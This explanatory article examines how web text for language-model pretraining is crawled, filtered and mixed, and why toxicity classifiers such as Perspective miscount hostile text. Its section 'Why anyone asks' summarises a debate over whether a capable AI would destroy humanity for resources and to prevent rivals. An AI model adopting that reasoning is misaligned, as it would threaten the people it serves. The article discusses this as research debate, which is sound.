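# Hostile and prosocial attitudes toward humans in the web text used to train language models

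## What pretraining text is and what it means to count attitudes in it

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train the model by adjusting it to predict trillions of tokens of existing writing, most of it from the public web. That writing includes recipes, patents, news reports, software manuals, advice to strangers, insults and racist propaganda. Some of it is hostile, meaning it expresses ill will toward a person, a group or humanity as a whole. Some is prosocial, meaning it expresses care for others or was written to benefit its readers. The size of these shares, and whether they help predict how a model will treat people, both depend on what happens to the text before and after the model learns from it.

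### Pretraining, base models and post-training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model receives a passage and outputs its probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure reduces the average, over all tokens, of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The formula does not include what the text is about or whether anyone approves of it, so a model scores well by continuing a text in kind, whether it is a condolence letter or a threat.

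Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. A user can still get it to do a task by writing an opening whose natural continuation is the answer. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat translated to French is...".

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and often also by reinforcement learning, which trains it to produce outputs that score well. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material for mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of training for long documents.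 The midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so an Olmo 3 base model has already learned from some assistant-style text before post-training begins.

### How a crawl becomes a corpus

Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of public web pages, has been running since 2007 and is the main raw source of web text for pretraining. It reports that its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, but most others rely on Common Crawl because running a crawler is expensive.

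Several public corpora derived from Common Crawl appear repeatedly in the research. C4, an early one, is a filtered version of a single crawl from 2019. FineWeb, from Hugging Face, draws on 96 crawls and holds 15 trillion tokens. DCLM is a testbed for comparing filtering methods. The paper that introduced it, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), describes filtering a pool of 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, down to a training corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens.

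The first step is text extraction, because a stored web page consists mostly of code, menus and notices. For August 2026, the raw files take up 84.78 tebibytes after compression and the archive's plain-text version 5.84, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Penedo and colleagues found that the plain-text version still contained too much menu text, and both they and Li and colleagues got better models by running a stricter extraction tool on the raw files. The choice of tool also matters for counting attitudes, because dropping the comment thread under a news article leaves a different text, perhaps with a different tone.

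FineWeb next filters pages by language. It keeps a page if a classifier gives it a score of at least 0.65 for English, so a count in FineWeb covers only English writing.

Duplicates are hard to remove because copies on the web are seldom exact. Penedo and colleagues break each document into overlapping runs of five words and compute 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. They treat two documents as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any group, and remove one of them. For a pair with similarity s, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% at s = 0.75 and 5% at s = 0.5. The team was disappointed with the result of applying this across all 96 crawls at once. In a crawl from 2013, the tenth of the text they kept was worse than the nine tenths they removed, and had more advertisements and lists of keywords. They decided to remove duplicates only within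 each crawl, so a page that stayed online for years can appear in FineWeb many times.

Quality filters are either rules or trained classifiers. C4's rules keep only lines that end in a punctuation mark and discard any page containing a word from a list of "bad words". In FineWeb, a first round of filtering left about 36 trillion tokens, removing duplicates cut that to 20 trillion, and further rules cut it to 15 trillion. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) describes a popular trained filter that ranks pages by how well a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts them. Li and colleagues had more success with a simple word-based classifier. They trained it to distinguish random web pages from instruction-style texts and high-scoring posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and kept the top 10% of documents.

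Both teams judged the quality of filtered text by training a model on it and testing that model on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They did not select for goodwill toward people, though the filters do change how much hostile text remains, and a classifier trained on patient explanations presumably also favours helpful writing.

In the last step, mixing, developers combine web text with other sources and repeat what they favour. For the first Llama model, 67% of the mix came from Common Crawl and the rest from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and a question-and-answer site. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another openly documented model, describes weighting web documents by their number of copies. A document with two to five copies enters the training mix three times, and one with more than a thousand enters ten times. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish the *pool* of cleaned text,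 9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, from the *mix* of about 6 trillion that the model trains on. The mix may repeat some parts of the pool and leave out others.

### Why anyone asks

The older reason for studying hostile text in these corpora is a practical concern, raised by Luccioni and Viviano, that even a small fraction of hateful sites could lead a model to reproduce hateful language when given a prompt likely to elicit it.

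A newer reason comes from a dispute about what very capable AI systems would do with people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI indifferent to humanity would destroy it, both for resources and to stop people from building rivals. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that killing everyone would gain such a system very little, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference about humans would settle the matter. Christiano said that an AI might care about people slightly, or might "just not like humans very much". Soares holds that instilling even a tiny amount of the right kind of care is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving an AI good aims.

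Training text is one possible source of a small preference. Some people hope that a system that learned by predicting human writing will keep some of the kindness in it. Others answer that the same writing is full of indifference and contempt for outsiders, and that imitation could pass these on just as well. Both sides rely on a claim about the text that someone could in principle check.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope on other grounds in *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider the idea that human preferences will "rub off" on an AI through a giant corpus, and expect a connection that is "tangential, strange, and complicated". If they are right, the proportion of kind to hostile text hardly matters, since neither kindness nor hostility would carry over in a recognisable form.

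*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the same site, argues in a footnote that an AI that acquired preferences from whatever concepts its training text mentions would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven, unless it had some bias toward the things people speak of fondly. This objection applies only if mention alone shapes the preferences. Writers also take a favourable or unfavourable stance toward what they mention, and they mostly condemn murder when they write about it. A count has to record that stance to be relevant to the dispute, and this is much harder than finding words.

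### The text, its writer and the model

"The web is full of hatred", "people are full of hatred" and "the model will be full of hatred" are claims about different things, though it is easy to assume that one implies the next.

The attitude a *text* expresses is what a competent reader would take its words to convey about their target. This can differ from the attitude its *writer* held. A historian can reproduce an order for a massacre without sharing its hatred, and a company whose website says it cares about visitors may mainly want to sell them something. Much web text comes from templates and expresses attitudes that nobody held. Even the sincere writers are not a representative sample of humanity. Luccioni and Viviano point out that Common Crawl over-represents heavy internet users, who tend to be younger, English-speaking and from richer countries.

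The disposition of a *model* is what it would tend to do toward people, if it has any stable tendency. A base model's output depends heavily on the text before it. The same model can continue a letter to a grieving friend warmly and a racist tirade viciously, and neither output by itself establishes an attitude of the model's own. Post-training also changes the behaviour. Ettinger and colleagues produced three variants from the same base model, and therefore from the same pretraining text: one that reasons at length before answering, one that answers briefly and directly, and one that had reinforcement learning alone.

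An audit of a corpus measures how common attitudes are in the text. We also need evidence about who posts and why before drawing conclusions about the writers. Inferring a model's disposition from how common an attitude is requires an argument about training, which depends on further premises.

### Pages, sentences and tokens

Prevalence is the share of a corpus that has some property, and it depends on the unit counted. In an invented corpus of 1,000 pages, three are hateful, and each of those has ten times as many tokens as an ordinary page. The hateful share is 0.3% of pages but about 2.9% of tokens, because the three hateful pages have as many tokens as 30 ordinary pages, and the whole corpus has as many as 1,027.

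Now suppose that each ordinary page has 20 sentences and each of the three hateful pages has 200, that all sentences are the same length, and that only ten sentences on each hateful page are themselves hateful. The share counted by sentences falls to 30 in 20,540, or about 0.15%. If the developers' mixing rule repeats the three hateful pages five times, every figure rises.

| What the count covers | Each page appears once | Hateful pages appear five times |
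|---|---|---|
| Hateful pages, as a share of pages | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Tokens on hateful pages, as a share of tokens | 2.9% | 13.1% |
| Hateful sentences, as a share of sentences | 0.15% | 0.65% |

Real corpora are more uneven than this. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) counted about 365 million documents and 154 billion tokens in C4, an average of roughly 420 tokens per document. Document lengths range from 5 to 101,898 tokens. In The Pile, a corpus that combines web text with books and other sources, the longest document is an encyclopedia of the social sciences with more than 28 million tokens. Which website ranks first in C4 also depends on the unit, since the *New York Times* has the most pages but Google's patent archive has the most tokens.

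For a question about training, counting tokens makes the most sense, because pretraining minimises a loss averaged over tokens, and a page ten times as long contributes ten times as many terms to that average. But any errors in labelling the text carry over into the token count. If a page has ten hateful sentences and 190 harmless ones, labelling the whole page as hateful counts the tokens in all 200. Labelling each sentence separately avoids this, but it removes the context that would show whether the writer was quoting someone.

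The stage at which someone counts can affect the result more than the unit they count. If a filter keeps a tenth of the 1,000 invented pages, as DCLM's filter does with real pages, it may remove all three hateful pages or keep all three, so their share of the remaining 100 pages could be anywhere from zero to 3%.

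## What toxicity classifiers measure

Web corpora are too large for people to read, so researchers count hostile text with a classifier, a program that learns from examples people have labelled and then labels new text. For most of the past decade the standard choice was Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Its main output is a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used its scores to remove text from language models' training data in 29 of these papers and to evaluate language models in 61. Many published figures on hostile text in corpora also come from classifiers of this kind.

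### A definition made for comment sections

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. This definition suits a newspaper that wants readers to stay in its comment section. Toxicity in this sense depends on wording and on how other people react, but hostility, or ill will, does not. A crude racist insult is both toxic and hostile. Friends who swear at each other over a football match are using rude words without ill will. A columnist may express a great deal of ill will in polite language, for example by calmly arguing that a minority should lose its citizenship.

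Under the published definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's annotators were told to label a comment toxic if it seemed to meet either condition. The classifier therefore learned a broader category than its users thought they were measuring. The assumption that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

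Perspective gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and a few other attributes. The identity-attack score comes closest to measuring hatred of a group, and some researchers have used it that way. Others used the general toxicity score and presented their results as findings about hate speech or political incivility. It is a poor measure of incivility. In one test on tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's best F1 against human judgments was 0.33. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

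### What a score stands for

Jigsaw normalised its toxicity scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any ordinary corpus, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that a text from an ordinary corpus has a 90% chance of being toxic. Suppose the score is a perfectly accurate probability for the balanced dataset. Texts scoring 0.9 there would include nine toxic ones for every harmless one. In a corpus where only 0.3% of texts are toxic, the odds that a text with the same score is toxic are 9 × 0.003/0.997, or about 0.027, which is a probability of 2.6%. In practice, researchers choose a threshold and count every text above it as toxic. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual threshold between 0.5 and 0.7.

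Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each submitted text, a limit that its published documentation omits. An average C4 document has perhaps 1,700 characters, so if it were submitted whole, Perspective would score less than a third of it. A hateful comment at the bottom of the page would not affect the score. An auditor can avoid this by scoring each page in short pieces, but that again loses the context.

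The scores for the same text also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions, and it announced updates only in an online group that, by its own account, could not cover all of them. Hartmann and colleagues report that another team rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of text openings for testing whether language models produce toxic continuations. About 10,000 openings no longer counted as toxic and 232 newly did, which cut the number of toxic openings by 49%. A researcher who compared corpora scored a few years apart could have reported a large fall in toxicity that came entirely from changes in the tool.

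Comparisons between languages have a similar problem. Nogara and colleagues machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. The median toxicity score was 0.132 for the originals and 0.012 for the translations. The difference probably comes from how Perspective handles German rather than from translation softening the tone, because the scores of Italian tweets hardly changed when they were translated the same way. Moderators who relied on the scores would have removed about four times as many tweets in the original German as in English translation.

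### Swearing and contempt

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) compared Perspective's scores with the judgments of 17,280 people in the United States. Five people rated each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan without seeing the surrounding conversation. Their ratings correlated with Perspective's scores at only 0.39, and they found only about half of the comments scoring 0.9 or higher to be at least moderately toxic. The study oversampled comments from score ranges where people tend to disagree, so an overall error rate would mean little, but the oversampling does not explain the poor agreement within the top range.

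To find out why Perspective's scores differed from people's ratings, the team hand-sorted the 200 comments with the widest gaps. Perspective scored 100 of these much higher than people did, and 82% of those involved profanity that the raters did not mind. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though every rater found it harmless. People rated the other 100 as more harmful than Perspective's scores indicated. Of these, 39% were identity attacks on minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people, 17% were political messages, and 9% were threats of violence or rape. These percentages describe the most extreme disagreements and would probably differ for ordinary ones. They do suggest that the tool responded to particular words, as does "nofuckingbody", which scored 0.21 as a single word and 0.93 with spaces.

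Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, found much the same when they scored the tweets of several thousand users. Most tweets that scored above 0.8 were short and contained a swear word. "Stay the fuck at home! Hahah", from the early months of the pandemic, scored 0.95. A post calling immigrants "INVADERS" scored 0.47, and one that used a racial slur for a Black congresswoman scored 0.34. With the usual thresholds, a count of toxic text would include the first tweet and leave out the other two. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

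Human ratings also vary with the rater. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, at least one of the five raters disagreed with the others on 85% of comments. The odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. Even when all five raters agreed that a comment was toxic, they almost never chose the same set of reasons. Any classifier trained on such labels therefore depends on who the raters were, and nobody outside Jigsaw knows who labelled Perspective's training data.

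### Identity terms and dialect

Jigsaw's researchers found a fault in an early version of their own classifier. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from the discussion pages where Wikipedia editors argue about articles. It gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

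The team then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used such words harmlessly. To test the result, they generated 77,000 short sentences by inserting identity terms into templates, half of them abusive and half not. A randomly chosen toxic sentence now scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 96.0% of the time, up from 95.2%, with almost no change on ordinary comments. In 2020, Jiang and Vosoughi tried similar sentences on the public service and found improvements for some examples but further false alarms for others.

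Dialect causes larger errors. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on a standard collection of labelled tweets. It marked as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that human annotators had considered inoffensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in English typical of white Americans. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95%. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found bias in the same direction in all five.

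Part of the bias comes from the annotators. Sap and colleagues asked people whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were yes. When they told a separate group of annotators which dialect the tweets were in, the share fell to 33.1%. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study by Sap's group in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

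Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested several tools on tweets, YouTube comments and interview transcripts, and still found bias against African American English in most of the tools. In one of their examples, Perspective scored a text containing the complaint "The police murder us" as more toxic than a sentence saying that African Americans "deserve to die respectfully".

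Developers who filter a corpus with such a tool will remove a disproportionate amount of writing by and about Black and LGBTQ+ people. An auditor who then measures the filtered corpus with the same tool will find little or no toxicity, because the filter has already removed everything the tool flags. The audit will also miss any polite contempt that the filter missed.

### Five hard cases

The five kinds of text in the table show how far toxicity and hostility can diverge. The last column separately gives the result to expect from a classifier that responds mainly to wording.

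| Text | Toxic by Jigsaw's published definition? | Hostile? | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly swearing | No, because nobody wants to leave | No | High |
| A polite argument for expelling a minority | Arguably, because it is disrespectful and may drive members of that minority away | Yes | Low |
| A slur quoted in a court report | No | The quoted speaker is, the reporter is not | High |
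| Counterspeech, meaning a reply that opposes hate | Sometimes, if the reply is itself rude | At most toward the person attacking others | Often high |
| A slur that the group it targets has reclaimed | No, among people who use it this way | No | High |

A reader who knows who is speaking to whom can apply the published definition to these cases fairly well. Perspective didn't have that information, so it gave a sentence the same score whether a racist wrote it, a journalist quoted it or a friend said it as a joke. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which the tool labelled counterspeech as hateful and scored reclaimed slurs as toxic. They also report that it systematically missed hatred that a reader can recognise only with background knowledge.

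Polite arguments for expelling a group are the most important case for a study of attitudes, because the hostility lies in what the writer proposes. A definition of hate speech can explicitly include such arguments. In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2023) told annotators to count calls to exclude or segregate a group as hate speech, along with insults and incitement. They trained a classifier on these labels, applied it to 1.15 million tweets from German political discussions between 2015 and 2018, and scored the same tweets for toxicity with Jigsaw's model.

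The two measures rose and fell together over the four years, including a sharp rise during the refugee crisis of 2015. This suggests that toxicity scores may track changes in hatred within one population even when they misjudge many individual texts. But Lasser and colleagues rescaled each series to its own minimum and maximum before comparing them, so the similar curves do not show that the two measures found similar shares of hostile text, which is the quantity a corpus count is meant to estimate.

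A single toxicity score also cannot handle quotations correctly for every purpose. If a court report quotes a slur, someone checking whether the word appears in a model's training text should count it, but someone studying the attitudes writers express should leave it out or record it separately as depiction.

### After Perspective

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026. It says AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and it offers no direct help with moving to another. After that date nobody will be able to rerun an analysis that used Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can at least compare later tools with it.

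Some of the replacements share its faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and according to its documentation it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Resende and colleagues tested it, among other tools, for dialect bias. OpenAI's free moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and the company can change the underlying model without renaming it, so results from different years may again not be comparable.

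Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that classify text according to a written policy included in their input. A general-purpose language model can do the same if the user describes the category in a prompt. This is an advance for counting attitudes because an auditor can ask about ill will toward a group, even when the writer expresses it politely, and can supply the surrounding page. But each auditor now writes a separate definition, so two studies with slightly different prompts may count different things. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their prompts and settings.

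A capable language model is very unlikely to mistake "holy shit, you are perfect!" for abuse, but it is less clear whether such models are accurate enough to audit a corpus. Hartmann and colleagues assessed the newer tools from their design and documentation and ran no tests of their own. An auditor would need the models' error rates for dialect, quotation and polite hostility on web pages, which a model's fluent explanations can't replace.

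### Why small error rates matter

Even a much better classifier can be wrong about most of the pages it flags when hostile pages are rare. Suppose that 300 of 100,000 pages, or 0.3%, are hostile, and that a hypothetical classifier flags 80% of the hostile pages (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It correctly flags 240 pages, but it also flags 1,994 of the 99,700 harmless ones. Of the 2,234 pages it flags, which make up 2.2% of the corpus, only about one in nine is hostile.

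The general formula for the flagged share, where p is the true prevalence, is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). When p is small, the second term dominates, so the result depends mostly on how the classifier treats harmless text. The same invented classifier gives these results at other levels of prevalence:

| True share of hostile pages | Share of pages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
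|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 0.3% | 2.2% | 11% |
| 0.6% | 2.5% | 19% |
| 3% | 4.3% | 55% |

A classifier with 98% specificity would flag 2% of the pages in a corpus that had no hostile pages. If one corpus had ten times as much hostility as another, the classifier would flag only about twice as many pages in it. At a prevalence of 0.3%, specificity would have to be nearly 99.8% for half of the flags to be correct.

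An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them, but the rates depend on what is in the corpus. If the error rates Sap and colleagues reported for each dialect also applied to harmless web pages, changing one page in a hundred from white-aligned English to African American English would raise the flagged share by about 0.37 percentage points without making the text any more hostile. That increase is larger than the hostile share in the example.

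## How much hostile text the corpus audits have found

Published estimates of toxic or hateful text in web corpora range from 0.01% to nearly 18% of documents. The corpora differ, but most of the variation comes from what researchers counted and how. For a study of attitudes, the most important distinction is between text that promotes hatred or violence and text that discusses it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) drew this distinction in *Towards Safer Pretraining* and estimated that 0.2% to 0.3% of the pages in three large web corpora promote hatred or violence.

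### The first counts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, examined the text used to train GPT-2, about 8 million documents that OpenAI had collected by following links from Reddit, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of about the same size. They counted a document as toxic if Perspective gave it a score of 0.5 or more. By this measure, 4.3% of OpenAI's documents and 2.1% of OpenWebText's were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and offensive Reddit communities.

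Three of the researchers judged 100 OpenWebText documents themselves and reported 88% agreement with Perspective. But when only about 2% of documents are toxic, disagreement over a few in every hundred is enough to double the number counted as toxic. A later version of Perspective would probably have given lower figures, as it did for the test openings the team drew from OpenWebText.

OpenWebText records the address of each page, so the team could look up where on Reddit people had shared it. At least 212,000 documents, or 3%, were linked from communities that Reddit had banned or had quarantined by restricting access to them. GPT-2's text included at least 40,000 documents linked from a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump and 4,000 linked from a banned forum called WhiteRights. Documents from such communities scored as toxic more often than others. But the 3% is not a count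 of hostile pages, because a link in a racist forum can lead to an ordinary news report.

Luccioni and Viviano searched Common Crawl itself for hate speech instead of toxicity. They ran three detectors on 5.8 million pages, taken from 1% of the files in the November and December 2020 crawl. HateSonar, a simple statistical classifier trained on tweets and forum posts, flagged 4.02% of the pages. Delimit, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24%. A list of terms from Hatebase, a database of hateful vocabulary, flagged 6.38%.

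The detectors found different pages, so their similar totals don't confirm one another. The word list picked up racial slurs. HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories, and many of Delimit's pages were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The word list's total also depends on how many listed terms a page must contain. At least one appeared on 17.78% of pages, at least three on 6.38% and at least ten on 1.16%. Luccioni and Viviano required three because single matches are often false alarms. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, later ran a refined list from the same database on newer pages, and the list's five most frequent matches included "slave", "married to" and "of white".

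Luccioni and Viviano looked through samples of the flagged pages but did not estimate how often each detector was wrong. The true share of hateful pages could therefore be far below 4%.

### Two answers for the same corpus

Elazar and colleagues measured toxic language in ten corpora using a list of offensive words and a classifier. In C4, the word list flagged 0.01% of documents and the classifier flagged 5.75%.

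The low figure of 0.01% mostly reflects how thoroughly C4's developers applied their "bad words" filter, which left little for a second, similar list to find. Leaving aside terms for minorities, the second list matched offensive words only 47 times in C4's 154 billion tokens. It matched them 84.7 million times in The Pile, which is less than twice as large and had no such keyword filter.

The classifier had learned from 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter and did not depend on a fixed list. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it caught subtler toxicity that the filter had missed. Some of the excess may also be error, because the classifier judged each sentence separately and a single flagged sentence was enough to flag the whole document. If it wrongly flags each harmless sentence with probability e, independently, it will flag a harmless document of n sentences with probability 1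 − (1 − e)ⁿ. An average C4 document has perhaps 20 sentences, and at that length an error rate of 0.3% gives 5.8%. Such a classifier could therefore produce the whole 5.75% in a corpus with no toxic text. Elazar and colleagues don't report its actual error rate on C4.

Such rules also make long documents look worse than short ones. The next table covers five of the ten corpora. The first and last columns of figures come from dividing the published totals.

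| Corpus | Tokens per document | Documents flagged by classifier | Documents flagged by word list | Offensive words per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 420 | 5.75% | 0.01% | 1 |
| OpenWebText | 970 | 16.5% | 13.8% | 480 |
| The Pile | 1,360 | 8.3% | 7.7% | 310 |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 5,340 | 9.6% | 17.0% | 140 |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 13 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 950 |

When documents are classified by the word list, scientific papers have the highest share of toxic documents of the ten corpora. A paper of 5,000 tokens has many chances to contain a listed word, perhaps in a medical or biological sense. Per token, though, the papers contain less than a third as many offensive words as OpenWebText. Image captions have the highest rate per token, but they are so short that fewer than one in a hundred contains a listed word.

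Gehman and colleagues put the toxic share of OpenWebText at 2.1%, while Elazar and colleagues put it at 13.8% and 16.5%. Both teams studied a corpus of that name with about 8 million documents, so the eightfold difference between the lowest and highest figures must come almost entirely from the method.

### Promoting hatred and discussing it

None of these counts separates pages that incite hatred from pages that report or condemn it. Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft built their audit around this distinction. They sorted harmful subject matter into five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm (including misinformation and biased narratives), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Within each category, they labeled a page "toxic" if it promotes the harm and "topical" if it discusses the subject without promoting it, as an encyclopedia's account of American riots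 does. Their "toxic" label also covers politely worded pages, so "harmful" is a clearer word.

One audit used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify 3 million pages by categories described in a prompt. The pages came from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a million from each.

| Share of pages that | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote any of the five harms | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Promote hate or violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
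| Promote ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Have harmful sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Promote illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Promote self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Discuss hate or violence without promoting it | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

A page can belong to several categories, so the separate harms add up to slightly more than the total.

Most of the harmful pages are not hostile. More than half of those in Common Crawl are sexual. The largest group in FineWeb promotes self-inflicted harm. Across the corpora, 91% of the harmful pages in that category involve extreme dieting or suicidal ideation. A page of dangerous diet tips can injure its readers without any ill will toward them. Pages that promote hate or violence account for about 5% of the harmful pages in Common Crawl, 14% in C4 and 8% in FineWeb. Quoting 4.1% as the hostile share of the web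 would overstate this category about twentyfold.

Some hostility falls outside that category. Mendu and colleagues' example of harmful ideological content is a Reddit thread with an obscene title about conservatives, which expresses contempt for a political group. Luccioni and Viviano noticed that pornography can also express contempt. Counting every page that promotes ideological harm as hostile would raise the figures to at most 0.4% for Common Crawl, 0.8% for C4 and 0.9% for FineWeb. These figures are too high, because the ideological harm category includes health misinformation.

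Pages that discuss hate or violence outnumber pages that promote them by six to one in Common Crawl, nine to one in C4 and twelve to one in FineWeb. A method that selects pages by subject or vocabulary will therefore mostly find news, history and criticism. Mendu and colleagues also sorted the pages by topic. They found more news, law and health pages and fewer shopping pages in the two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb, than in Common Crawl, which explains why a larger share of the filtered pages discuss harmful subjects.

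Small percentages still amount to a lot of text. In C4, 0.3% is about 1.1 million pages, or some 460 million tokens if those pages are of average length.

### How far to trust the labels

A sample of a million pages is large enough to make sampling error negligible, so the accuracy of these figures depends on the labelling. To test the prompt, two in-house experts labelled 491 pages selected to cover all five categories. At most 43 of those pages promoted hate or violence. In that category, 73% of the prompt's flags were correct (precision), and they covered 61% of the true cases (recall). The prompt did better on harmful pages as a whole, with 87% precision and 79% recall, compared with 80% and 51% for Perspective.

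If the precision and recall for hate also held in the corpora, false positives and false negatives would nearly cancel out, and the true share in C4 would be 0.3% × 0.73/0.61, or about 0.36%. But the test set had 59 pages that discuss hate or violence and 43 that promote them, while in C4 the ratio is nine to one. Pages that discuss hate or violence are the ones the prompt is most likely to misclassify. Mendu and colleagues say it was especially error-prone on pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it.

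The prompt correctly flagged 61% of 43 pages, or about 26, and its precision of 0.73 implies about ten wrong flags. If all ten were pages that discuss hate or violence, the prompt mislabelled about 16% of such pages in the test set. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 0.45% of C4, which is more than the 0.3% it flagged in total. Ordinary pages must therefore be easier to label than the test pages. Even so, an error rate of 5% on pages that discuss hate would account for about half of the pages it flagged in C4.

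The count could also be too low. The test pages came from a pool that an earlier prompt had picked out of a million pages as possibly harmful, so the test could not include any hateful page that prompt had missed. In a separate trial on about 200 pages from search engines, the earlier prompt missed no hateful pages.

The result also depends on the model that applies the prompt. The team had tuned the wording for GPT-4o, which found 79% of the harmful test pages. With the same prompt, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, its smaller Gemma 2 27B found 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. Repeating the study with one of the other three models could therefore produce a much lower estimate of harmful text in the same corpora.

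The paper's text conflicts with its table of results in two places. The text gives harmful shares of 0.45% for C4 and 0.29% for FineWeb, but that pair of values matches no column of the table. It also puts pornography at 78% of the harmful content in Common Crawl, while in the table all sexual content makes up 2.2 of 4.1 percentage points, or about 54%. The table is more reliable because it agrees with the overall ranges given elsewhere in the paper.

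The labels are accurate enough to estimate that roughly a few pages in a thousand promote hate or violence. They are too uncertain to establish whether such pages are really more common in C4 or FineWeb than in unfiltered Common Crawl.

### What filters remove, and whose text

C4 has no less hate than Common Crawl, despite a filter that removes documents containing listed words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without this filter. The filter had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (about 8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that stayed, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

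The word list began as a way to keep a search engine from suggesting embarrassing searches, and it includes "sex". Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups consisted of scientific, medical, legal or political writing. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity, and some of those removed discussed same-sex marriage.

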